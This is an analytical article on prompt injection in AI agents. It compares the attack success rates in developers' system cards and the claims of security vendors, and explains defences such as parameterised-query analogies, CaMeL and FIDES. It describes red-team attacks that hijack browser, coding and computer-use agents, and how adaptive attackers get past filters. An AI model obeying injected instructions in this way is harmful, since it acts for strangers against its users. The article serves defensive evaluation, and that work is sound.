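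Anthropic wrote that the 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune.

#### Why the rate without safeguards went up

The failure rate for the newest Opus model on its own rose from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The test changed between those dates, so the increase doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 was four times as easy to hijack. In November, an automated attacker combined techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts per environment, and Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered. By May, Anthropic was using attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 environments, with ten attempts at each. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 50.7% of attempts on this harder test, so Opus 4.8 was an improvement over that model.

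Results for Claude Mythos Preview show the effect of changing the test more directly, because the model stays the same. *Section 8*, a set of notes on that model's system card, reports that attackers broke one of 148 browser environments when Mythos Preview had no safeguards, compared with 119 (80.41%) for Opus 4.6. In the later test with 129 environments, VentureBeat reports that 5.9% of attempts against Mythos Preview succeeded. That is about 76 successes, which at ten attempts per environment must have involved at least eight environments. The share of broken environments therefore rose from 0.7% to at least 6% without any reported change in the model.

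#### Why the rate with safeguards differs

Opus 4.8's protected rate is 0.5% in the May card and 0.08% in the July card. The unprotected rate is 31.5% in both, so the attacks and the model seem to be the same, but the safeguards differ. The May figure is for the safeguards in Claude's Chrome extension and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and the July figure is for auto mode, which Anthropic calls its strongest set of safeguards.

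In 1,290 attempts, a rate of 0.5% is only six or seven successes and 0.08% is one, so chance could explain the difference. With reasoning off, successes instead rose from none in May to one in July. The Opus 4.8 figures alone don't justify concluding that auto mode is six times as good as what came before.

In the July card, where both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 have auto mode, their results differ by a single attempt. The more important mistake would be to compare the May card's 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with the July card's zero for Opus 5, because a reader may then credit the new model with the fall.

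The Decoder suggested in its headline on the July result that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser. But auto mode also reduced the failure rate of the much weaker Claude Mythos 5 to zero, so auto mode contributed more to the result than Opus 5 did.

#### Which configuration a customer gets

Which column fits better depends on how a customer uses the model. According to VentureBeat, developers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface get it without the product's safeguards, so 3.70% is closer to their failure rate than 0%. Cowork, by contrast, always runs the probes (the detectors on incoming text), even with auto mode off.

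The July browser table has no figure for the detectors alone. Anthropic says it left that configuration out to compare the raw model with its safest setup. That comparison is reasonable for research, but a Cowork user without auto mode can tell only that the rate is probably between 0% and 3.70%. The coding and computer-use tables include results for the detectors but not for auto mode.

OpenAI's tests of ordinary mistakes show that the measured improvement between models depends on whether the model is tested alone or as part of the product. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and counted outcomes such as leaked data and unauthorised purchases. Without further instructions, the rate of these outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra, a factor of more than five. By default, however, users get a confirmation policy, which tells the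 model when to stop and ask for approval. With the policy, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, a factor of less than three. The improvement that users experience is smaller because the policy more than halved the older model's rate but reduced the newer model's only slightly.

OpenAI switches off the surrounding safeguards when it tests its models on harmful requests, because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet its standard. That is a sensible aim for a developer, but a customer choosing a product also needs the failure rate with the safeguards on.

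### One average or several rates

For Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, the July card gives protected rates of 2.09% for coding, 5.11% for computer use and 0.08% for the browser. A simple average would be 2.4%, which is roughly right for coding, less than half the rate for computer use and 30 times too high for the browser. Without safeguards the order is different, and the browser is the worst surface of the three by a wide margin. (The attackers and the safeguards also differ between the three tests, so the rates don't measure the surfaces alone.)

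OpenAI's 99.79% for Astra is an average of this kind, taken over all the indirect attacks in the internal test, with each query to the model counting equally. The Gray Swan result in the same card also combines coding, tool use and computer use in one figure. A company that wants an agent only for coding can't tell from either number whether coding is one of the areas where the model resists attacks better.

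OpenAI breaks down the results of its workplace tests by type of failure. With the confirmation policy, Astra's overall failure rate is 3.0%, but the rate is 4.5% for data leaks, 4.3% for unauthorised transactions and zero for destructive actions. The breakdown matters because a hospital and an online shop would presumably care about different types of failure.

An average also depends on which attacks it includes, and changing them sometimes reverses a ranking. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. The first column below shows OpenAI's results as TechRepublic reported them. The second shows Anthropic's results from running the models on Gray Swan's benchmark.

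| Model | OpenAI's indirect test, share of attempts | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

In OpenAI's test, Luna is the safest of the three versions and Sol the weakest, though the differences are small. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the order is reversed and the differences are large. Neither company explains the reversal. The tests use different attackers and count tries differently, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, any of which might contribute. A buyer who picked the cheapest version because of OpenAI's averages would be surprised by the Gray Swan results.

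Choosing one result for a summary has a similar effect. In the summary of its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic highlighted the model's result on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, the best that any model had achieved. It called Mythos 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on the wider set of attacks. But in the browser test without safeguards, those two models had very different failure rates, 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5's 29.7% was close to the worse one. In September 2026, Anthropic again put the Gray Swan benchmark in the summary, saying that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on that test.

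An outside benchmark deserves some prominence over a test that a company designs and runs by itself, because other people help to build it and it includes other developers' models. But it is a poor guide to how a model will do in a browser, as Mythos 5 shows.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its short summary for Astra, gives no prompt injection rate. It describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol and refers readers to the full card. It does give numbers for other results, such as the number of internal coding tasks in a simulation of misbehaviour.

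### Rankings and decimal places

Anthropic prints the best score in each column in bold and underlines the second best. Readers who see one score in bold can easily forget the caption about the margin of error.

Claude Sonnet 5 has the best score in the browser test without safeguards and with reasoning on. Attackers broke nine of the 129 scenarios against it and 11 against Opus 5, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap is wider when measured by attempts, of which 0.93% succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5. With reasoning off, attackers broke seven scenarios against Sonnet 5 and 15 against Opus 5. Sonnet 5 is probably the more robust of the two in this test, but readers have to compare several columns to work that out, because the bold type marks the best score whether or not the lead is due to chance.

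A model's ranking also depends on which models it is compared with. Anthropic introduces Opus 5 as its "most robust Opus-class model to date" across the surfaces it tests. The claim has to be limited to Opus-class models because, as Anthropic states further down, Sonnet 5 did better in coding and in the browser without safeguards. The browser table also leaves out Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. If the table had included Mythos Preview's 5.9% failure rate, readers could have seen that Mythos 5 was about five times as easy to hijack in the browser.

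Decimal places can make a small test look large. VentureBeat reported in its February article that an attacker with 200 tries against Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and eight scenarios out of 14, and the computer-use test in the Opus 5 card has 14 scenarios. If the February test was the same size, the safeguards protected three more scenarios. A difference of three scenarios is weak evidence that the safeguards help, which would have been easier to see if the results had been reported as 11 of 14 and eight of 14.

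The November browser results look more reliable because each bar in the chart covers roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. But the gap between 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance even if every attempt were independent, and clustering by environment increases the uncertainty. The drop from 7.6% to 1.4% with the new safeguards is far too large to be due to chance.

In the Astra card, OpenAI prints 95% confidence intervals beside its results on a fixed set of jailbreaks without cluttering the table. It describes one decline in a test with images as not statistically significant, and says that half the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker whose output it had kept out of training. Its prompt injection results would be more useful if they included the same kind of information.

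### What developers leave out

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lacks a test that earlier cards had. For Opus 4.8, outside red-teamers spent a week attacking the model live, for money, in a bug bounty. Anthropic discloses in a footnote that the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up and that it would add the results later. The gap was still significant at release, because the attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, while people in a live bounty would have looked for weaknesses specific to Opus 5.

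Results for a flagship model may also leave out cheaper models in the same family. OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card in September. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives indirect injection robustness scores of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna, which would mean failure rates of 2.87% and 4.20%, at least 13 times Astra's. Cross takes these figures from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card, and dates the release of the results two weeks later than OpenAI's change log does. The figures are therefore not a good basis for a decision, but they are a reason to look up the rate for the exact model.

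Google's omission is larger, because Gemini 3's launch material had no prompt injection rate and VentureBeat found that the red teaming in Google's separate safety framework report did not cover prompt injection. Google does measure the risk, however. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind research paper, covers both an undefended model and defences. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains the method. An automated attacker refines an injection, and Google then measures how often the injection extracts private information from a varied set of conversations.

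Google argues that only strong attacks are worth using, since weak ones reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. Its attacker doesn't know the conversation in advance, so one injection has to work across many of them. This is harder than in Anthropic's coding test, where the attacker practises on the same scenarios, so it should lower the attack success rate, other things being equal. There seems to be no good reason to leave the results of such a serious method out of any new Gemini's model card, and VentureBeat reports no explanation from Google.

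When a developer doesn't publish a failure rate, other people's tests can provide one. The public competition on Gray Swan's platform, for example, covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic includes rival models in its chart for the Gray Swan benchmark. Among those rivals, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest failure rate, at 16.5% within 15 tries. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because that model was included in the competition that supplied the attacks.

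Figures that a developer publishes about its rivals need some caution, even when the developer is careful. Anthropic chose which benchmark results to publish, and its own model comes first in the chart. But two government institutes and other developers helped build the benchmark, and OpenAI has since published results from a later version. The one model in both publications, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed within 15 tries 20.0% of the time on Anthropic's set of 1,130 attacks and 27.0% of the time on OpenAI's set of 1,810.

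Because of that difference, Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Scaling it down in proportion to Sol's two results would give about 6%, which is still higher than Opus 5's rate. That estimate assumes the larger set is harder for every model to the same degree. Also, the Astra figure comes from a version with its safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without any.

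## What do sellers of AI security products claim, and who checks them?

Companies in the AI security market mostly sell filters, attack testing or both. A filter, which sellers usually call a guardrail, checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever looks like an attack. In attack testing, often called automated red teaming, a program generates attacks on the customer's system and records which ones work.

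In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff, who ran an early prompt injection competition called HackAPrompt, describes how the two products can lead to a sale. He calls his example somewhat speculative. A company's head of security, worried about prompt injection, asks a vendor for help. The vendor attacks the company's models, shows that they can produce all sorts of bad outputs, and offers a guardrail that it says will catch almost all such attacks.

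Companies that sell filters benefit from a low attack success rate with their product switched on, but companies that sell testing benefit from a high one, since few customers will pay for a test that finds nothing. A company that sells both benefits if the rate is high before a customer buys its filter and low afterward.

### Four claims

The filter claims below come from CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents at runtime* and from Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* and *The leading security platform to secure your AI future*. The testing claim comes from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*. All four were online in 2026.

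| Seller | Claim | Test | Denominator | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | "99% Detection efficacy of prompt attacks" | "internal benchmark testing" | Missing | Missing |
| Lakera (May) | "97.7% PINT Score" | PINT, Lakera's own benchmark | Missing here, but published elsewhere as 3,007 inputs | 0.16%, with no test named |
| Lakera (November) | "0.01% production false positive rate" | Live use, with no details | Missing | This is the claim, and no detection rate accompanies it |
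| PromptArmor | "leading ASR on frontier models from every provider" | FrontierBreach, its own benchmark | Five tries, but no number of cases in the leaderboard's notes | Not applicable, as it tests models and not filters |

CrowdStrike's 99% figure could come from a test of 100 attacks with one miss or a test of 10,000 with 100 misses. The exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate extends up to 5.4% in the first case and about 1.2% in the second. A buyer also can't tell what counted as a prompt attack, or whether anyone revised the attacks after seeing the filter respond.

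Lakera's 97.7% is a score on the PINT benchmark, which mixes prompt injections and jailbreaks with harmless chats, documents and inputs that resemble attacks (Lakera, 2024). It is not a detection rate, because a filter also earns credit for leaving harmless inputs alone. The score also seems to be a weighted average, because no whole number of correct answers out of 3,007 gives the 98.0964% that Lakera lists for its filter in June 2024. If the score were a simple average of the detection rate and the share of harmless inputs let through, a filter with a score of 97.7% and a false positive rate of 0.16% would miss 4.4% of attacks, rather than the 2.3% a reader would get by treating 97.7% as a detection rate.

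Lakera's advertised false positive rates also vary. They include 0.16%, 0.01%, and "as low as 0.1-0.2%" after tuning the filter to a customer's own data. All three could be accurate for different traffic, but the highest figure, 0.2%, is 20 times the lowest.

PromptArmor gives more detail, including a 95% interval for each model's rate and a statement that every model ran at medium effort. The percentages are consistent with 210 test cases per model. Claude Opus 5 failed in 10.0% of cases, give or take 4.2 points, compared with 2.0% within 15 tries on the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic uses. A high rate is a selling point for PromptArmor because it suggests strong attacks, which do make a test more useful. But its claim of "leading" rates for every provider is hard to verify. GPT-6 Astra failed in 7.6% of PromptArmor's cases, less than the 8.5% that OpenAI reported from Gray Swan's benchmark,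 although the Gray Swan attacker had up to 15 tries.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, has published a much fuller account. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models for the company, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% of the single prompts and 11.16% of the attacks in conversation succeeded, compared with 18.10% and 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro.

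Conley and Chang write in their subtitle that frontier models "collapse" under this pressure, which fits Gemini 3 Pro but not the whole group. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversation than on single prompts. The 6,986 attacks also came from only 1,456 conversations (about 97 per model), so they provide less information than the same number of independent attacks would. Conley and Chang do state the most important limitation, that they tested the models without the filters a finished product might have. A company that sells filters has an interest in high failure rates for unfiltered models, but readers can allow for that because the setup is public.

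### Why a detection rate needs a false positive rate

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. Of a million inputs, 100 are attacks and 999,900 are harmless. The filter catches 99 attacks, misses one and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

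*d* × *b* / [*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the share of inputs that are attacks (the base rate). When attacks are rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is close to 1, so the false positive rate has far more influence on precision than the detection rate does. Raising detection from 99% to 100% in the example would catch one more attack and leave all 9,999 false alarms in place.

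A million inputs is a realistic number, since Lakera advertises more than a million transactions a day for a single application. Reviewing the 9,999 false alarms at two minutes each would take a person about 333 hours. A filter with the same 99% detection rate but a false positive rate of 0.16% would raise about 1,600 false alarms, and 6% of all its alarms would be real. At 0.01%, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and half of all its alarms would be real. A security team could probably review every alarm from only the last of these three filters.

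The false positive rate isn't enough by itself either, because a filter that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. Sellers can measure false positives in live use fairly easily by reviewing the alarms. Missed attacks are harder to count, because sellers would have to search the inputs that raised no alarm, nearly all of which are harmless. That may be why a seller would quote a "production" false positive rate without a production detection rate, although Lakera gives no reason.

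### Comparisons by sellers

Lakera describes PINT as a neutral benchmark, and its own filter ranks first on the published list. Lakera promises never to train the filter directly on the test inputs, and keeps them private so that competitors can't train on them either. But some of the attacks in the test come from Lakera's proprietary database, which includes attempts by players of its online game, Gandalf, and the company says it built the filter's capabilities on proprietary databases that also draw on Gandalf. Even if no inputs are shared, Lakera's filter was probably developed using more attacks of that style than competing filters were.

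Other sellers also come first in their own comparisons. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* ranks the company's detector ahead of Lakera's. Johnston (2025), in *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary*, reports that the security company Alice tested six detectors on more than 28,000 prompts and that its own had the highest precision (0.890) and F1 score (0.857). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so these scores imply that Alice's detector caught about 83% of attacks and missed roughly one in six. Its precision would be lower in live use if attacks are rarer there than in the test.

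The same filter can score very differently in different comparisons. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 92.8% on PINT in February 2025. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, a web page that names no publisher, reports that the same product detects only 5.7% of attacks and flags 0.3% of harmless inputs. The top filter on that page, from GuardionAI, detects 84.6% of attacks but flags 16.3% of harmless inputs. An anonymous table is weak evidence, and the two tests differ in both language and attacks. Still, a buyer who saw only one of these results would form a very different opinion of Bedrock depending on which one it was.

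Lakera itself warned about this problem in a 2024 webinar announcement, *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*. It argued that developers had tuned their products to the public benchmarks until the scores meant little, and that 99% accuracy on such a dataset doesn't make a filter effective in practice.

### How a fixed test produces a perfect score

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, report an attack success rate of 0% across 400 evaluations and 55 different attacks. They tested three defences on two older models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B. The defences were a filter with fixed rules, a language model that screened the user's input, and a language model that checked the answer before release.

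Only 200 of the 400 evaluations used a defence. The other 200 tested undefended models, and 55 of those attempts succeeded (the number of different attacks also happens to be 55). So about 145 of the 200 defended attempts would probably have failed anyway, and the evidence that the defences work comes from the remaining 55 or so. With no defence failures in 55 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5.5% on the defences' failure rate against attacks that can beat an undefended model. The bound would be higher if those 55 included repeats of the same attack.

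The list of attacks was also fixed. Hossain and colleagues built the rule-based filter from patterns in the same dataset they used to test it. A program that compared each input with a stored copy of the 55 attacks would have scored 0% too, but would have missed any attack with a few words changed. The two defences that use language models are more flexible, but nobody revised an attack after seeing how these defences responded.

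All three defences got the same perfect score. Hossain and colleagues conclude that thorough detection matters more than sophisticated design, but an equally good explanation is that the test was too easy to reveal differences between the designs. They also say the defences preserved full functionality for harmless queries, without giving a false positive rate. Their abstract claims "100% mitigation", but their conclusion is much more modest and acknowledges that adaptive attackers might find ways around the defences.

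### Do filters deter attackers?

Schulhoff thinks that filters don't work and that most customers learn nothing from attack testing. He argues that every current language model has weaknesses, so an automated attacker will always find thousands of prompts that succeed, whichever model the customer uses. He recommends testing the connections between the model and other software instead, for example by checking which data the model can reach and whether its code runs in isolation.

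He co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, the 2025 paper on adaptive attacks, and objects to the filters mainly because sellers test them on fixed prompts written to attack something else. He also says that people in the industry complained to him about misleading tests and a heavy reliance on English. He thinks a filter that doesn't work can be worse than none because it makes its owner overconfident.

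Schulhoff adds that a 99% detection rate means little because there are vastly more possible prompts than atoms in the universe. This argument is weak, since a random sample can give a good estimate of a rate in a population of any size. A better reason for doubt is that attackers don't choose prompts at random and can keep searching for the 1% that go undetected.

"Don't work" is also too sweeping a claim. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested stopped nearly all of one attacker's attempts but made little measured difference against another. Schulhoff has a commercial interest too, since he sells courses in AI red teaming and his company offers private attack tests.

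The sellers' best reply is that layers of filters make attacks take more work. Gamble (2025), in *Pangea Unveils Definitive Study on GenAI Vulnerabilities*, reports on a competition that Pangea, a seller of guardrails, held in March 2025. More than 800 people made nearly 330,000 attempts to get past the defences in three virtual rooms of increasing difficulty. About one attempt in ten succeeded where basic instructions to the model were the only defence. Pangea says that several layers of defence reduced successful attacks "by orders of magnitude". Only one contestant, a professional security tester, escaped from all three rooms, and he spent two days developing the attack that got him out of the last one.

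Pangea's announcement doesn't give the exact success rates with layers, or a false positive rate. If "orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold, the success rate fell from 10% to 0.1% or less, and the average number of tries per success rose from ten to at least 1,000. That would discourage many people typing by hand, but it would matter much less to someone with a program that can make 1,000 tries overnight.

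Schulhoff disputes that filters deter attackers. He says that filters sometimes slowed people down in his own competitions but didn't make them give up. However, contestants who volunteer to break a filter have good reason to continue and usually lose nothing when an attempt fails. Pangea's contestants were in much the same position, so these competitions don't show how an attacker would behave if a failed attempt could lead to a blocked account or a call to the police.

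A filter hinders attackers most when the defender acts on its alarms, and whether that is practical depends on the false positive rate. Suppose a company locks an account after one alarm. If the filter detects 99% of attacks, an attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding before losing the account. But if the false positive rate is 1%, an honest customer has about a 50% chance of being locked out within 69 inputs. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, that chance falls to about 0.7%, which the company might accept.

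### Regulators and unsupported rates

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about a product's performance, and several of its cases concern advertised detection or accuracy rates. It doesn't approve such claims in advance.

Evolv sells AI weapons scanners, which the FTC said were in more than 800 schools. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Under the proposed settlement, Evolv may not misrepresent its detection ability, its false alarm rates or the results of any testing, and some schools may cancel their contracts. Evolv told the BBC that the FTC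 "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology".

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content, according to the FTC's complaint of April 2025. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado marketed the tool for much broader use. A security filter that performs well on one collection of attacks could likewise perform worse on others. In August 2025 the FTC approved a final order requiring Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes a claim about effectiveness, and to keep that evidence.

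IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. In a December 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate support for its security claim that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video.

In September 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over an even lower advertised failure rate. Pieces sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, and it claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General found the figure "likely inaccurate". To support such a rate with 95% confidence, a tester would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces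 must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it denies wrongdoing and stands by its rate.

The FTC has become more lenient towards AI companies in some respects since 2025, but not about false performance claims. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the agency cancelled an earlier order against an AI writing service, on the grounds that a tool isn't illegal just because customers might misuse it. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems, which says that wrong outputs don't necessarily break the law, but that a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely they are. Understating a failure rate could count as such a misrepresentation.

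In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. They had sold advertisers a service that supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations picked up by their devices. The FTC alleged that the service didn't listen to anyone (DiResta) and that the firms were reselling email lists. The case concerned a capability that didn't exist, which is easier to prove than an overstated detection rate.

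These cases give sellers a reason to keep evidence for their claims, but buyers can't rely on regulators to catch a bad figure in time. Two years passed between the stabbing and the action against Evolv. The companies settled, so the complaints remain allegations and no court ruled on how much evidence a seller needs to claim a detection rate.

### Contracts that forbid publishing tests

Customers could check sellers' claims themselves and share the results, but some software licences forbid it. These terms are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published database comparison angered Oracle in the 1980s.

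Security vendors have also gone to court over independent tests. In 2017 CrowdStrike sued to stop NSS Labs, which tested security products, from publishing results for CrowdStrike's Falcon software. The court refused to block publication. In 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry standards group, alleging that they had conspired to restrict independent testing, partly through contract terms. CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled in 2019, and NSS Labs acknowledged that the Falcon results were inaccurate and withdrew them.

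The faulty results are a good reason to let a vendor inspect a test and reply to it. Banning publication would be a poor response, because it would also suppress accurate results and leave buyers with only the vendor's own figures.

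## When is an attack class eliminated and not merely reduced?

A safety control reduces an attack class if fewer attacks succeed with it than without it, which can be shown by measuring how often attacks succeed in a test. It eliminates the class if no attack of that kind can work, and showing this requires an argument from stated assumptions.

A measured reduction can disappear when attackers change their methods. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that blocked every attack in a fixed set but let 28.0% through once the attacker adapted. A claim of elimination also covers attacks in the class that nobody has thought of yet, but it fails if one of its assumptions is false.

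### SQL injection

The standard example of elimination is SQL injection, an attack on websites that keep their records in a database. The database takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop looks up orders by customer name, and its programmer builds each command by pasting in whatever the customer typed. The database receives a single piece of text, with nothing marking which words came from the programmer, so a customer who types SQL instead of a name may be able to make the database run their own command.

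A parameterised query prevents it. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?

The database works out the structure of the command from this text alone. It treats what the customer typed only as a value to compare with the names in the table. If someone types a complete SQL command, the database looks for a customer of that name and finds nobody. This works for every input, so the shop doesn't need to recognise attacks or measure how many get through. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) contrasts such queries with web application firewalls, which filter out known attacks and are at best a safety net.

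The argument assumes that the database handles placeholders correctly and that programmers use them wherever outside text enters a command. One forgotten query can leave a website open, so the fix did little good until most programmers had adopted it. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that descriptions of SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

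### Why a language model is different

In a December 2025 article, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns security professionals against treating prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection. A database carries out commands in one process and stores and compares data in another. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page all become tokens in the same sequence, so the model has no equivalent of SQL's placeholders.

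Developers can train a model to prioritise some text, mark the untrusted parts, or add a detector. David C regards all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can always trick into misusing its privileges, and limiting what it can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

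This is a strong argument about current models, but it doesn't prove that every future model will have the same weakness. Red Hat describes an experimental method called ASIDE, in which the application marks which tokens are data and the model represents them differently internally. That is closer to a placeholder, but the model still has to learn from training what the difference means, so the evidence for the method's security is still a measured rate. Red Hat calls the technique "not yet perfect".

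The NCSC argument also concerns the model, not the software around it. A developer who assumes that attackers will fool the model can build the rest of the system so that they achieve little by doing so.

### How CaMeL restricts an agent

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, takes this approach. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a meeting reminder.

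A "privileged" model receives the request and writes a short program to fetch the last email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder to that address. It writes the program before the email is fetched and never receives the email's text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a second, "quarantined" model, which reads the email but has no tools and can only return a value. Hostile instructions in the email may fool the quarantined model completely, but they can't add a step to the program.

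Injected instructions could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything derived from that value inherits the tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, the policy might allow a reminder to go to a known contact but require the user's approval for any other address.

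The first part of the design keeps the agent's actions within a plan that depends only on trusted information, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity. Outside data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but can't add new ones. The second part, the tags and policies, limits where data can go.

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before anything runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states and examines every path through them. If a path breaks a rule such as "never disconnect a computer without approval from the incident team", it sends that path back to the model for repair. It simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

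### How FIDES differs

FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the agent plan one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels: whether it is trusted, and who may read it. When the agent combines data *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

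FIDES enforces two main policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if untrusted data had no influence on it. Information may go only to people allowed to read it. To keep the agent useful, FIDES hides untrusted text behind a variable name, which the agent can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the agent opens the variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks consequential actions from then on.

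When the agent must know something about the text, a quarantined model can answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The policy may accept the answer because it gives an attacker only one bit of influence, though this relaxes the guarantee slightly.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o against a strong attack from AgentDojo. Without policy checks, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either one. The elimination therefore comes from the checks, and hiding data mainly helps the agent complete more tasks under them.

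The zero reported for FIDES depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on, and Costa and colleagues discounted all three after reading them. Across the whole test, the cases they discounted included messages that the policy allowed and attacks that changed only the wording of a text. A user who acted on a summary altered in this way might consider the attack successful.

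### What the guarantees leave open

These designs control what an agent does but can't ensure that what it reads is true. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a web agent that fixes all its possible operations before it starts work on the live site. The design is meant to prevent hijacking completely, but the paper explicitly excludes misinformation and manipulated outcomes, so a false review could lead the agent to recommend the wrong laptop without violating the guarantee.

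*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical screen. Injected instructions can't add actions there either, but misleading content on the screen can still push the agent onto a harmful branch of its own plan. The researchers' attacks got past the checks they added against this, and they expect any such check to be probabilistic. Their system therefore eliminates the first attack class and at best reduces the second.

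Mistakes in the tracking are another weakness. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, identify two ways for secret information to escape CaMeL's tags and note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof behind it. They built an agent on an interpreter with computer-checked proofs of its security. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Even a proven system can have a failure rate above zero, because the proof concerns how information flows, while the benchmark counts whether the attacker's goal came about.

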